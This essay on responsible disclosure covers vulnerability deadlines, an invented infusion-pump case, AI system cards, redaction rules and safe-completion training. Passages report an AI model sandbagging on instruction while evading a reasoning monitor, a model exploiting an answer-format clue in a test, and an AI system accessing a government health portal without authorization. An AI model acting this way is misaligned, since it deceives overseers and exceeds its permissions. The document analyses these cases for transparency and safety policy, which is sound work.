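Many claims cannot be reduced to a calculation that a program can check, so people have to examine the evidence. Their verdict is worth more under certain conditions.

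The reviewers should test the claim themselves. The six firms that check Anthropic's findings reproduce each flaw, which is much better evidence than an expert's opinion of a written report. Reviewers also need the right to examine more than the discloser offers. If Anthropic chose only its most convincing findings for review, an honest verdict on each could still mislead readers about the rest.

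It also matters who chooses and pays the firms that check the findings. Anthropic engaged its six firms, and a firm that hopes for more work has some reason to be generous, but it also has reason to be strict because maintainers will complain if it sends them false reports. The maintainers are a useful second check, since they know their own software and don't depend on Anthropic's approval. When they release a patch, they are usually accepting that something needed fixing.

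Reviewers should publish their own verdict, including any disagreement, as the American biosecurity board did with Fouchier's flu paper. Anthropic's ledger lists an outside firm's severity rating beside the model's, so readers can at least see when the two differ.

The main drawback of using reviewers is that each one learns the secret and could leak it. A small panel is safer, but its members may all miss the same problem. Reviewers can also be wrong, so they should say exactly what they tested and how.

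### A remedy for the pump

A zero-knowledge proof is a bad fit for the pump. The researcher's claim concerns a physical machine, and a program could test only a simulation of it. Readers would have to trust that the simulation behaved like the real pump. To let them inspect the checking program, she might also have to publish much of the manufacturer's update code, which would show attackers where to look. Building the simulation and the proof could take months, and hospitals need to decide now whether to switch off wireless updates.

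The independent laboratory that already has the technical details is the best choice. It should borrow a pump from a hospital, because the researcher could have altered her own. It then runs her attack program, measures the dose, switches off wireless updates and tries again. The Food and Drug Administration or a group of hospitals should choose the laboratory, and its fee should be the same whatever it finds. Its verdict, like everything else about the pump, is invented here:

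> We tested two pumps from a hospital's stock. We changed the dose on both over the wireless network, using the researcher's method. The method failed on both when wireless updates were switched off. We did not test other models, and we do not know how many people could discover the method themselves.

She should add a hash commitment, which takes almost no effort. She computes the hash of her full report, including a random string, and publishes it with the warning. The laboratory receives the same file and states in its verdict that the file matches the published hash. The main weakness of a hash is that it doesn't show whether the report is correct, but here someone independent has read the report and tried the method. When she releases the report, readers can confirm that it is the one the laboratory tested and that neither she nor the manufacturer has since rewritten it to look better.

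## Timing the release of the details

The pump researcher has published a hash of her report and promised to release the report itself when doing so is safe. Hospitals will need months to repair 40,000 pumps, so publishing too early would endanger patients. But if she sets no date, the manufacturer can put off the repair, and makers of other devices may keep repeating the mistake.

Software researchers usually practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details later on an agreed schedule. They disagree mainly about the schedule. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both announced much shorter schedules.

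### Why researchers publish the details at all

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Project Zero (2019, updated 2025) says that for more than a decade its researchers let each vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) decide when to publish the details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw. The team therefore began to set a publication date in advance and keep to it even if the vendor was not ready.

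Vendors have mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them before users could get a software update that fixed them. It also found that one vendor had become 40% faster over seven years. That comparison has no control group, so other changes in the industry may explain some of the improvement.

Defenders also need the details to test whether a patch works, detect attacks and decide which updates are urgent. Attackers compare the software before and after a patch to see what changed, but most defenders don't have time to do this. So withholding the details after a patch is out can hurt defenders more than attackers.

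Vendors have objected to fixed dates from the start. In January 2015 Google published flaws in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to patch them. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, a Microsoft director called the decision "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". A month later, Google (2015) defended deadlines by arguing that sophisticated attackers often already know about a flaw when Google's researchers find it. But it also began to allow 14 extra days when a patch was nearly ready, which addressed Microsoft's specific complaint.

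### One report under Project Zero's rules

Project Zero has changed its schedule several times. Its head replaced a 90-day rule with one known as "90+30" (Willis, 2021). If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. On November 13, 2026, the team dropped the extra 30 days and went back to publishing 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists.

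Suppose the team reports a flaw to a vendor on December 1, 2026, and publishes a short notice by about December 8 saying that it has reported a flaw. The table shows when the team would release the details under each rule.

| When the vendor releases its patch | Details under the old 90+30 rule | Details under the present rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 (day 47) | February 16 | March 1 |
| February 22 (day 83) | March 24 | March 1 |
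| Not by March 1 (day 90) | March 1, or March 31 if the team allowed two extra weeks | March 1 |

The present rule favors vendors that patch quickly, because each day sooner that a vendor patches gives its users one more day to install the update. Users have more time than they had under the old rule if the vendor patches before day 60, and less if it patches later.

The limit will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. With a 30-day limit, the details in this example would come out before either patch.

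Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons for the change, all connected with large language models. The models make it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she suggests treating the delay as zero, an assumption she calls reasonable but imperfect. Finally, her team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

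Some exceptions remain. The team may publish sooner if the vendor asks or if someone else has already made the details public. Flaws that attackers are already using have a separate schedule, which has normally allowed seven days. Hardware flaws can get more time because they are harder to fix. The team waited 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

### The early notice

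Project Zero began publishing the short notices in July 2025. Each one names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis introduced them because many products contain software from other companies. A chip manufacturer may repair its driver while a phone manufacturer that uses the chip keeps selling phones with the old one. He calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". With an early notice, the phone manufacturer can ask the chip manufacturer about the repair and prepare to include it. The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week* gives the further example of PC manufacturers, which coordinate their own updates with those for Windows.

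Willis argues that the notices do not help attackers, since they contain no technical details and nothing that the team believes would materially help someone find the flaw. He describes them as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". His argument is convincing for a product as large as Windows, which everyone assumes has undiscovered flaws. It is less convincing when a notice names a small component, or when many notices name the same component. In early November 2026, 30 of the 44 open notices concerned the software that Apple devices use to handle images. A reader could reasonably conclude that this software was a good place to look for more flaws.

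Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked that the notices put more pressure on vendors but worried that a notice without any indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in its competitors' products.

The public list of notices partly addresses his second concern, because Google's own products appear on it. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero listed six flaws that vendors had not fixed by the deadline, and five were in Google's Android and Pixel products. Two of those had been open since March 17. His first concern still stands, because a phone manufacturer could use a severity rating to judge how urgently to act, and the rating would add little to what an attacker learns from the product's name.

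The list has been less useful for tracking when patches reach the people who need them. The entry for the first known date on which a user's device had protection is "Unknown" in 46 of the 57 closed reports. In the other 11, it matches the date of the fix, apparently because those vendors send updates directly to users. The list therefore contains almost no information about the delay Willis wanted to measure.

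### Anthropic's deadlines and the European Union's

Anthropic has to publish flaws on a larger scale because its models find them faster than maintainers can repair them. It currently allows 90 days before publishing the details. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and 45 days otherwise. It may add 14 days if a vendor is making progress, and it aims to contact an outside coordinator if nobody replies within 15 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days.

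Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports. She is right about the likelihood, but under the publication rule for the pump, expected harm also depends on the size of the loss. A maintainer with ten reports and time to fix three should start with the most severe, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage that.

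They also treat the period after a patch differently. Anthropic normally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, and it may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to install or affects unusually many users. But in the same policy, Anthropic promises to share details after the deadline or the release of a patch, whichever comes first. VulnCheck complained in June that the policy appeared contradictory. Anthropic may mean that it will give a general description first and the technical details a month later. If so, it should say that.

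Deadlines also need enforcing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that have already passed the 90-day limit. This is considerate of overworked volunteers, but vendors may conclude that the deadline is negotiable. OpenAI has made fewer promises about timing, which its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves open by default.

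The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software, sets deadlines for reports to authorities. It covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and its reporting duties were set to apply from September 11, 2026. A manufacturer has to report in three stages:

1. Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it sends an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
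2. Within 72 hours, it adds general information about the product, the flaw and any protective measures.
3. Within 14 days of having a repair or another protective measure available, it sends a final report that describes the flaw and its severity.

The public does not see these reports, but the manufacturer also has to tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. When the law was a draft, security experts objected that governments would collect details of unrepaired flaws, which spies could steal or officials could misuse. The final version lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it to others when there are good security reasons.

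From December 11, 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about a flaw once they have released a repair. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the repair. The Act would not cover the pump, because the EU regulates medical devices separately.

### How long the details stay secret

A schedule works only if the details stay secret until the planned date. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. Kaminsky told a small group of engineers, who met at Microsoft's headquarters in March and worked secretly on a fix.

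On July 8, several major vendors released patches together. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, withheld the details, and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until he presented them at a conference on August 6. On July 21, a researcher who had not been told the details published a guess that was largely right. A security company that knew the details then posted an explanation by mistake. It soon removed the post, but others had copied it, and working attack code appeared within days.

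The engineers had kept the secret for months while few people knew there was anything to look for, but it lasted only 13 days after the announcement. The delay was still worthwhile because administrators could install the patch during those 13 days, though many had not finished when the details came out.

Two 2017 studies estimated how often people independently find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 attack programs from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. At a steady rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day wait would be about 1% to 5%, but the rate may not be steady. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that about 20% of Android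 flaws had a second discoverer within 90 days.

Neither group could count discoveries that attackers kept to themselves. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec, looked for those in 2012 by searching records from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Secrecy had failed to protect the first victims but had kept most attackers away, so both sides of the argument over deadlines can cite the result.

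These figures all predate AI models that can find flaws and study patches. The evidence from 2026 suggests much shorter times, but most of it is individual cases. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a common tool for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. The same work used to take experienced people days. When he reported a different flaw, in an online shop, he learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks.

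The article also describes a recent failure that resembles Kaminsky's. A researcher agreed with distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

Anand is an expert, and his one successful trial does not show how long attackers usually take. Silvanovich assumes the delay is close to zero but gives no measurements. The evidence on rediscovery is also incomplete. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but this is a count, not a rate, and it would rise if more people simply sent in reports. Rediscovery does seem to be increasing, since Google and Anthropic both see this in their own work. The size of the increase matters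 for choosing between 30 and 90 days, but neither company has published a figure that would show how large it is.

### Shorter deadlines and slow repairs

Project Zero's own list shows how far vendors are from a 30-day repair. The 46 flaws that the team had reported at least 90 days before November 3 are a fairer sample than the closed reports alone, which would give a misleading average because they leave out the slow repairs that are still open.

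| Time since the report | Reports closed, of 46 |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 |
| 60 days | 21 |
| 90 days | 37 |

At this pace, a 30-day limit would have made 31 of the 46 flaws public before a repair, compared with nine under a 90-day limit. The typical repair took about 70 days. Project Zero's published figures give about 75 days for flaws it reported in the second half of 2025, so vendors have hardly sped up on average. But they may work faster under a shorter limit, since some seem to plan their repairs around the deadline.

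Volunteers have done much better than large companies. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Silvanovich says that volunteer projects fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one, which took 31. But her team sent these projects a modest number of carefully written reports. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws, and maintainers had patched about one in eight by early November. In the same article, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

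Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. They also warned that a company with no hope of meeting a deadline may stop trying. Partly for these reasons, the team is shortening its deadline gradually over 14 months.

The advance in AI models that makes secrecy less reliable supports Project Zero's case for shorter limits, but it also weakens one of the team's arguments. In 2025 the team argued that publishing a few unrepaired flaws did not help attackers much, because turning a typical report into an attack took substantial extra work, and anyone able to do it could probably find other flaws. If models can now turn a patch into an attack in minutes, they can probably make good use of a detailed report too, which would make publishing an unrepaired flaw more dangerous.

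Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shorter deadline makes vendors repair 100 flaws 30 days sooner on average, but leaves 30 of them unrepaired on the day of publication, and attackers use ten of those. If attackers would have found and used 5% of the flaws during the 30 days saved, the shorter deadline prevents five attacks and causes ten. If they would have found and used 20%, it prevents 20 and still causes ten. A 30-day limit therefore makes sense if rediscovery is now very common, or if vendors repair nearly everything in time. Most large vendors do not yet do so, and nobody has measured rediscovery well, so lowering the limit gradually is more defensible than changing it immediately. Project Zero should be willing to stop at 60 days if many flaws are still unrepaired under that limit.

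### A schedule for the pump

These rules suit software that can update itself within days, but the pump takes much longer to update. Suppose the researcher reported the flaw to the manufacturer on April 20. The repair is due on July 15, and hospitals can install it on about 8,000 pumps a month, because a technician has to find each pump, wait until no patient is using it, and load the software by hand. Switching off wireless updates protects patients but rules out the quickest way to deliver the repair.

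Under Project Zero's present rule, the details would come out on July 19, when about 39,000 pumps would still have the flaw. Even if she waited until 30 days after the repair, about 32,000 would still have it. This flaw alone is enough to change a patient's dose, so Project Zero's argument that one flaw is rarely enough for an attack doesn't apply. Anthropic's policy is a better model because it allows extra time when a repair is hard to install.

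But she cannot count on secrecy for the whole five months. Once the manufacturer releases the repair, anyone who obtains it can compare the old and new software, and she should assume that a capable attacker will soon identify the faulty check that way. From July 15, patients' safety therefore depends mainly on hospitals keeping wireless updates switched off until they have repaired all their pumps. The manufacturer should say so clearly when it releases the repair.

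Her schedule, which is invented like the rest of the case, follows the marks in her guide:

| Date | What happens | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | She sends the manufacturer her report and this schedule | Nothing |
| May 11 | The independent laboratory has confirmed the flaw, and hospitals hear a few hours before everyone else | The warning, the advice to switch off wireless updates, the hash and the dates below |
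| First of each month from June | The manufacturer reports its progress | How many hospitals have switched off wireless updates and, later, how many pumps still need the repair |
| July 15 | The manufacturer releases the repair, and makers of similar devices can apply for more detail | That the fault is in the check on where an update comes from |
| About November 30 | Hospitals have repaired 90% of the pumps | The circumstances in which the check fails |
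| When every pump has the repair or is out of use | She confirms this with the manufacturer | The attack program and the rest of her report |

She publishes the location of the fault on July 15 because attackers can probably work it out from then on, while other manufacturers may not think to look for it. She withholds the attack program for much longer because it would also help unskilled attackers.

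Several of these steps depend on work by the manufacturer and the hospitals. If they never finish, the details stay secret forever, which would reward a manufacturer for delay. She therefore needs some dates that don't depend on anyone else. If the manufacturer has no repair by July 19, 90 days after her report, she announces that it has missed the deadline and gives the Food and Drug Administration everything she has. On April 20 of the following year, she publishes the faulty check and the circumstances in which it fails, even if some pumps still need the repair. Hospitals would know that date almost a year in advance and could replace any pumps they had not repaired.

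An attack would change the schedule. If someone used the flaw against a patient, hospitals would need to know within days what such an attack looks like on their networks, even though that information is partly operational.

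## How AI developers and their models draw the line

A company that releases powerful AI models faces the same decision as the pump researcher, but with every release, because it tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network and then has to report what it found. The model has to draw a similar line whenever a user asks about something dangerous.

### Two system cards from September 2026

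Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what protections they added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help making known weapons and CB-2 for help making new ones. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

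OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

| Layer | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
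|---|---|---|
| Existence | It could help with known chemical or biological weapons, but Anthropic doesn't think it could replace the experts needed for new ones. | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without guidance. |
| Management | Anthropic applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. | OpenAI limits the most advanced cyber features to vetted users and monitors the model for misuse and unauthorized actions. |
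| Operational | The summary mentions weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2 but does not describe them. | OpenAI withholds the names of the products Astra broke into, their configurations and how the attacks worked. |

Anthropic's summary does not describe the model's weaknesses. This omission is easy to defend, since a weapons maker could use a list of the tasks the model does badly to decide where to hire a human expert. But those weaknesses are also the main reason for the CB-2 decision. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several failings that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A reader who doubts the earlier decision therefore has reason to doubt this one.

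OpenAI describes its main cyber experiment in more detail. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, some standard tools, and the goal of breaking in. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

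OpenAI is withholding the product names and methods because some systems may still be unpatched, according to the card. This applies coordinated vulnerability disclosure to a model's test results, and the reason for withholding should no longer apply once the fixes are released. Until then, OpenAI could strengthen its claim by publishing hashes of the attack reports, as Anthropic does in its ledger.

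Stronger support would be useful because outside testing has not fully matched OpenAI's result. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because OpenAI gave the model more time or different targets, but readers can't tell because OpenAI withheld the details that would explain the difference.

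The card also withholds information about biological threats, for a different reason. OpenAI wrote three scenarios to test its protections, each with a particular pathogen and type of attacker. It withheld them because they "may pose information hazards", but showed them to selected outside experts for comment. The scenarios are closer to an idea hazard than to an unrepaired flaw, so there is no obvious point at which they would become safe to publish. OpenAI does name its cyber scenarios in general terms, such as an attack on industrial control systems. That probably reveals little, since the danger to such systems is well known.

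Some of the card's most useful disclosures are about the limits of OpenAI's protections. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose and hide this from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short version of the card for general readers, includes this decline among its seven main points. A statement about how a hazard is managed is more believable when it includes a failure like this one, and no one can learn how to evade the monitor from the failure rate.

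OpenAI disclosed the cyber hazard before it was certain of it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The notice gave defenders almost four weeks' warning before the release. Because it admitted doubt, OpenAI could have withdrawn the claim later without having misled anyone. A later update added that a group of testers would get the advanced cyber features first.

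### The STREAM standard

A threshold decision depends on the quality of the tests behind it, but publishing those tests can create problems. The questions may themselves be hazardous, and any that appear online may end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. A developer can still describe a test without publishing its questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what such a description should contain for chemical and biological tests.

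The standard has 28 criteria in six categories: how the test relates to a real threat, how its designers built and scored it, how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability, how the model performed, how people performed on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results. It also includes examples of good reporting. It is meant to let outsiders judge whether a test was rigorous, which many earlier reports did not make possible.

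Most of these criteria concern the existence layer. To judge how serious a hazard is, a reader needs to know how many questions the test had, who wrote them, and what score would be worrying. The answer key belongs to the operational layer, and the Astra card shows how much a developer can publish without it. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and based each threshold on human experts' scores.

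| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge that usually comes only from experience | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

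OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a test that marks refusals as wrong can understate what a model knows. The last column counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper limit on that knowledge. On the third test, this raises Astra's score by the equivalent of 16 questions out of only 60, from well below the threshold to well above it. OpenAI counts this as a pass and concludes that three of the four results are above the threshold. If the card had given only the raw scores, Astra would have seemed to pass only two.

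OpenAI also discloses other weak points in the card. It thinks two of the four tests may have become too easy to be informative. It used four other tests for the more serious question of whether Astra could help an expert create a new threat, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. But OpenAI says three of those thresholds were difficult to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It is also retiring an older test on which Astra scored zero, partly because some versions of the model had found a clue to the answer format in a variable name. These admissions help readers judge how far to trust the conclusion, without helping anyone make a pathogen.

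*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports that leading developers published in spring 2025. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to report without a checklist. It doesn't show whether they report more now that they have one.

A developer can fully describe a poor test, and completing all 28 items on the STREAM checklist may make the evidence look better than it is. STREAM is therefore more useful for finding what a report omits than for certifying its conclusion. The first version also covers only chemical and biological tests, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's report of its attack on the browser.

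### What the rules let developers remove

Three sets of rules govern much of what the largest developers publish about severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

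All three let developers remove sensitive text from what they publish.

| Rules | Permitted reasons for removing text | What the developer must tell readers | Who gets the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | What kind of material is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |
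| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California |
| EU code of practice | Protecting safety and security measures, or sensitive commercial information | No specific explanation of what is missing | The EU's AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |

The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with almost nothing redacted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in early 2026, before the law took effect, they rewrote much of it to follow California's law. Companies therefore don't have to write two different reports, but the amended law lacks the original bill's simplest check on whether a redaction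 was justified.

Under California's rules, readers learn that text has been withheld and roughly why, but they can't count on any official having read it. The EU's AI Office reads almost everything, but the public may not know where text has been removed. A developer that follows both sets of rules could publish an explanation of what it withheld everywhere and send the full text to every regulator that asks.

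California's requirement to describe what is missing makes a difference. OpenAI calls its published account of Astra's safeguards a summary of an internal report, which contains further details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that attackers could use. This gives a reason for withholding the details, but a reader can't tell whether the missing part is one paragraph or a hundred pages. The card's explanation of the browser experiment is better because it names the three kinds of detail that OpenAI removed and the danger of publishing them.

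Anthropic's practice has varied too. The published contents list of its February 2026 risk report, which assesses the dangers of all its models together, contains the entry "[Appendix redacted]". Like the title of the nuclear decision "Declassification of [DELETED]", the entry omits even the subject. Anthropic may have a good reason for that, but it could usually give some description, such as "This appendix describes a security measure that is still in use." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the scope and transparency of its redactions among the changes to its safety policy.

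The five-year rule is useful mainly if someone later asks for the text. A regulator investigating an accident could compare what the developer knew with what it published. The law would work better if developers also had to publish a hash of the full report on the day of release, because regulators could then detect any changes made to the hidden passages after an accident.

### Weak evidence behind a redaction

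The main objection to redaction is that readers can't tell whether the missing detail was dangerous or embarrassing. In a pilot version of its risk report, Anthropic (2025) says it removes text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The second reason has little to do with safety, and a company may regard its own weak arguments as commercial secrets.

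Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that developers describe running a test and learning a lot from it, then say in effect that "we are not going to tell you the results". He found this more often in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro than in Anthropic's 150-page card, which still had several examples. He accepts that there may be reasons for it, but his complaint is still fair, because when a company mentions a test without its result, the public learns only that the company was diligent.

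Even unredacted evidence about a threshold can be hard to assess. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, notes that the company relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of expert labor. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of came from a system card published in May. Expert evaluations may well be better than automated ones, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

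Developers usually answer this objection by giving a few outsiders full access. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. An internal team that had not written the report also reviewed them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes similar access to a later report. METR saw a version with five passages that the public version omits, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its review, METR also tries to mark every conclusion that depends on evidence the public cannot see.

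That last practice is valuable because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust. If METR's conclusion depended on the five hidden passages, the public would know that the published evidence was not enough. The arrangement still has weaknesses, because Anthropic decides whom to invite and METR relies on the company to answer its questions. An evaluator can also confirm that a hidden passage is dangerous to publish but be unable to check whether it is true.

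Outside evaluators need enough time as well as access. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent (on long tasks with tools). It warned that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough, and it made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. OpenAI published these reservations in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as the model's outside evaluators. The names help, but readers also need to know how long each evaluator had and what it was not allowed to see.

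The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had a Claude model review part of the August risk report and published the resulting criticism. The review took 24 minutes. The model first acknowledged a conflict of interest, then objected that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, and wrote that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

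A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, since the company trained it and chose what it could read. Still, the suggestion to publish an abstracted account of the incident is sound, because such an account would disclose that the hazard exists without disclosing how to use it. By redacting the incident completely, Anthropic withheld the information that outsiders needed most.

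Mowshowitz found the August report fairly reassuring as a whole. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praises the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, some of which he would not have expected it to admit. But his approval depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which he can't check.

### When the people affected don't know

Redaction lets readers see that something has been withheld, whereas an unannounced hazard can go unnoticed for months. In the OpenAI incident involving a Medicare portal, the access occurred in June 2026, but nobody discovered it until August. The Australian government received notice on September 10, and a hearing followed in October.

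At least 72 days passed between the access and the notice. For the first part of that time, OpenAI had failed to detect the access and so could not report it. But it discovered the access between 10 and 40 days before the notice, and during that time the government could not look for damage or close the route to the portal. Some delay is reasonable while a company checks what happened, but OpenAI could have sent a short private warning sooner. The existence layer takes only a few sentences, enough to say that someone or something had reached the portal, roughly when, and whom to call.

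OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it announced its concern about Astra's abilities a day after reaching its conclusion. Warning that a new model may be dangerously capable can help a company attract customers, because it also tells them the model is capable. Disclosure rules matter most for incidents such as unauthorized access to a government system, which companies have the least reason to disclose voluntarily because doing so wins them no customers.

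Current rules might not have helped. California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and New York will allow 72 hours. California's definition covers events such as injury caused by loss of control of a model or by its theft, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Access to a foreign health portal might not meet any of these conditions. Even if it qualified, the report would go to an office in California, which would be of little immediate use to the people running the portal.

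Anthropic has faced similar complaints about security incidents involving its own models. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that the company had not fully answered. Several concern only the existence and management layers. Casar asked which events Anthropic had disclosed to governments or affected parties, and whether it could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but without knowing which models and what period they covered, he could not tell whether three was the full count.

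He also asked for the instructions that Anthropic had given the models and the reasoning they produced. Those would reveal more about how to carry out an attack, and a company might reasonably show them to investigators in private. It has much less excuse for not answering the other questions, since a list of the parties it has notified would not help anyone repeat an attack.

### Training models to give the safe part of an answer

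For most of the history of chatbots, developers trained them to answer acceptable requests fully and refuse unacceptable ones. This works for requests with an obvious purpose, but many questions are ambiguous. A hospital technician and an attacker might both ask how someone could change an infusion pump's dose over a network. A model trained this way either refuses to help the technician or gives the attacker a full answer.

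*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a training method based on the content of the model's answer rather than the apparent purpose of the question. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the company's written safety rules before answering. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which each answer receives a score and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unsafe answers are penalized in proportion to how dangerous they are. Helpful answers score higher, and the help can be indirect, such as explaining why the model won't give a detail and suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

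A simplified version of the score shows why this changes the model's behavior. Suppose a grader rates each answer to the pump question from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and training rewards the product of the two. The ratings below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The pump has a flaw in its wireless updates. Switch them off, and ask the manufacturer when the repair will arrive. | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
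| The same advice, with a hint about which part of the update system to examine | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Full instructions for the attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |

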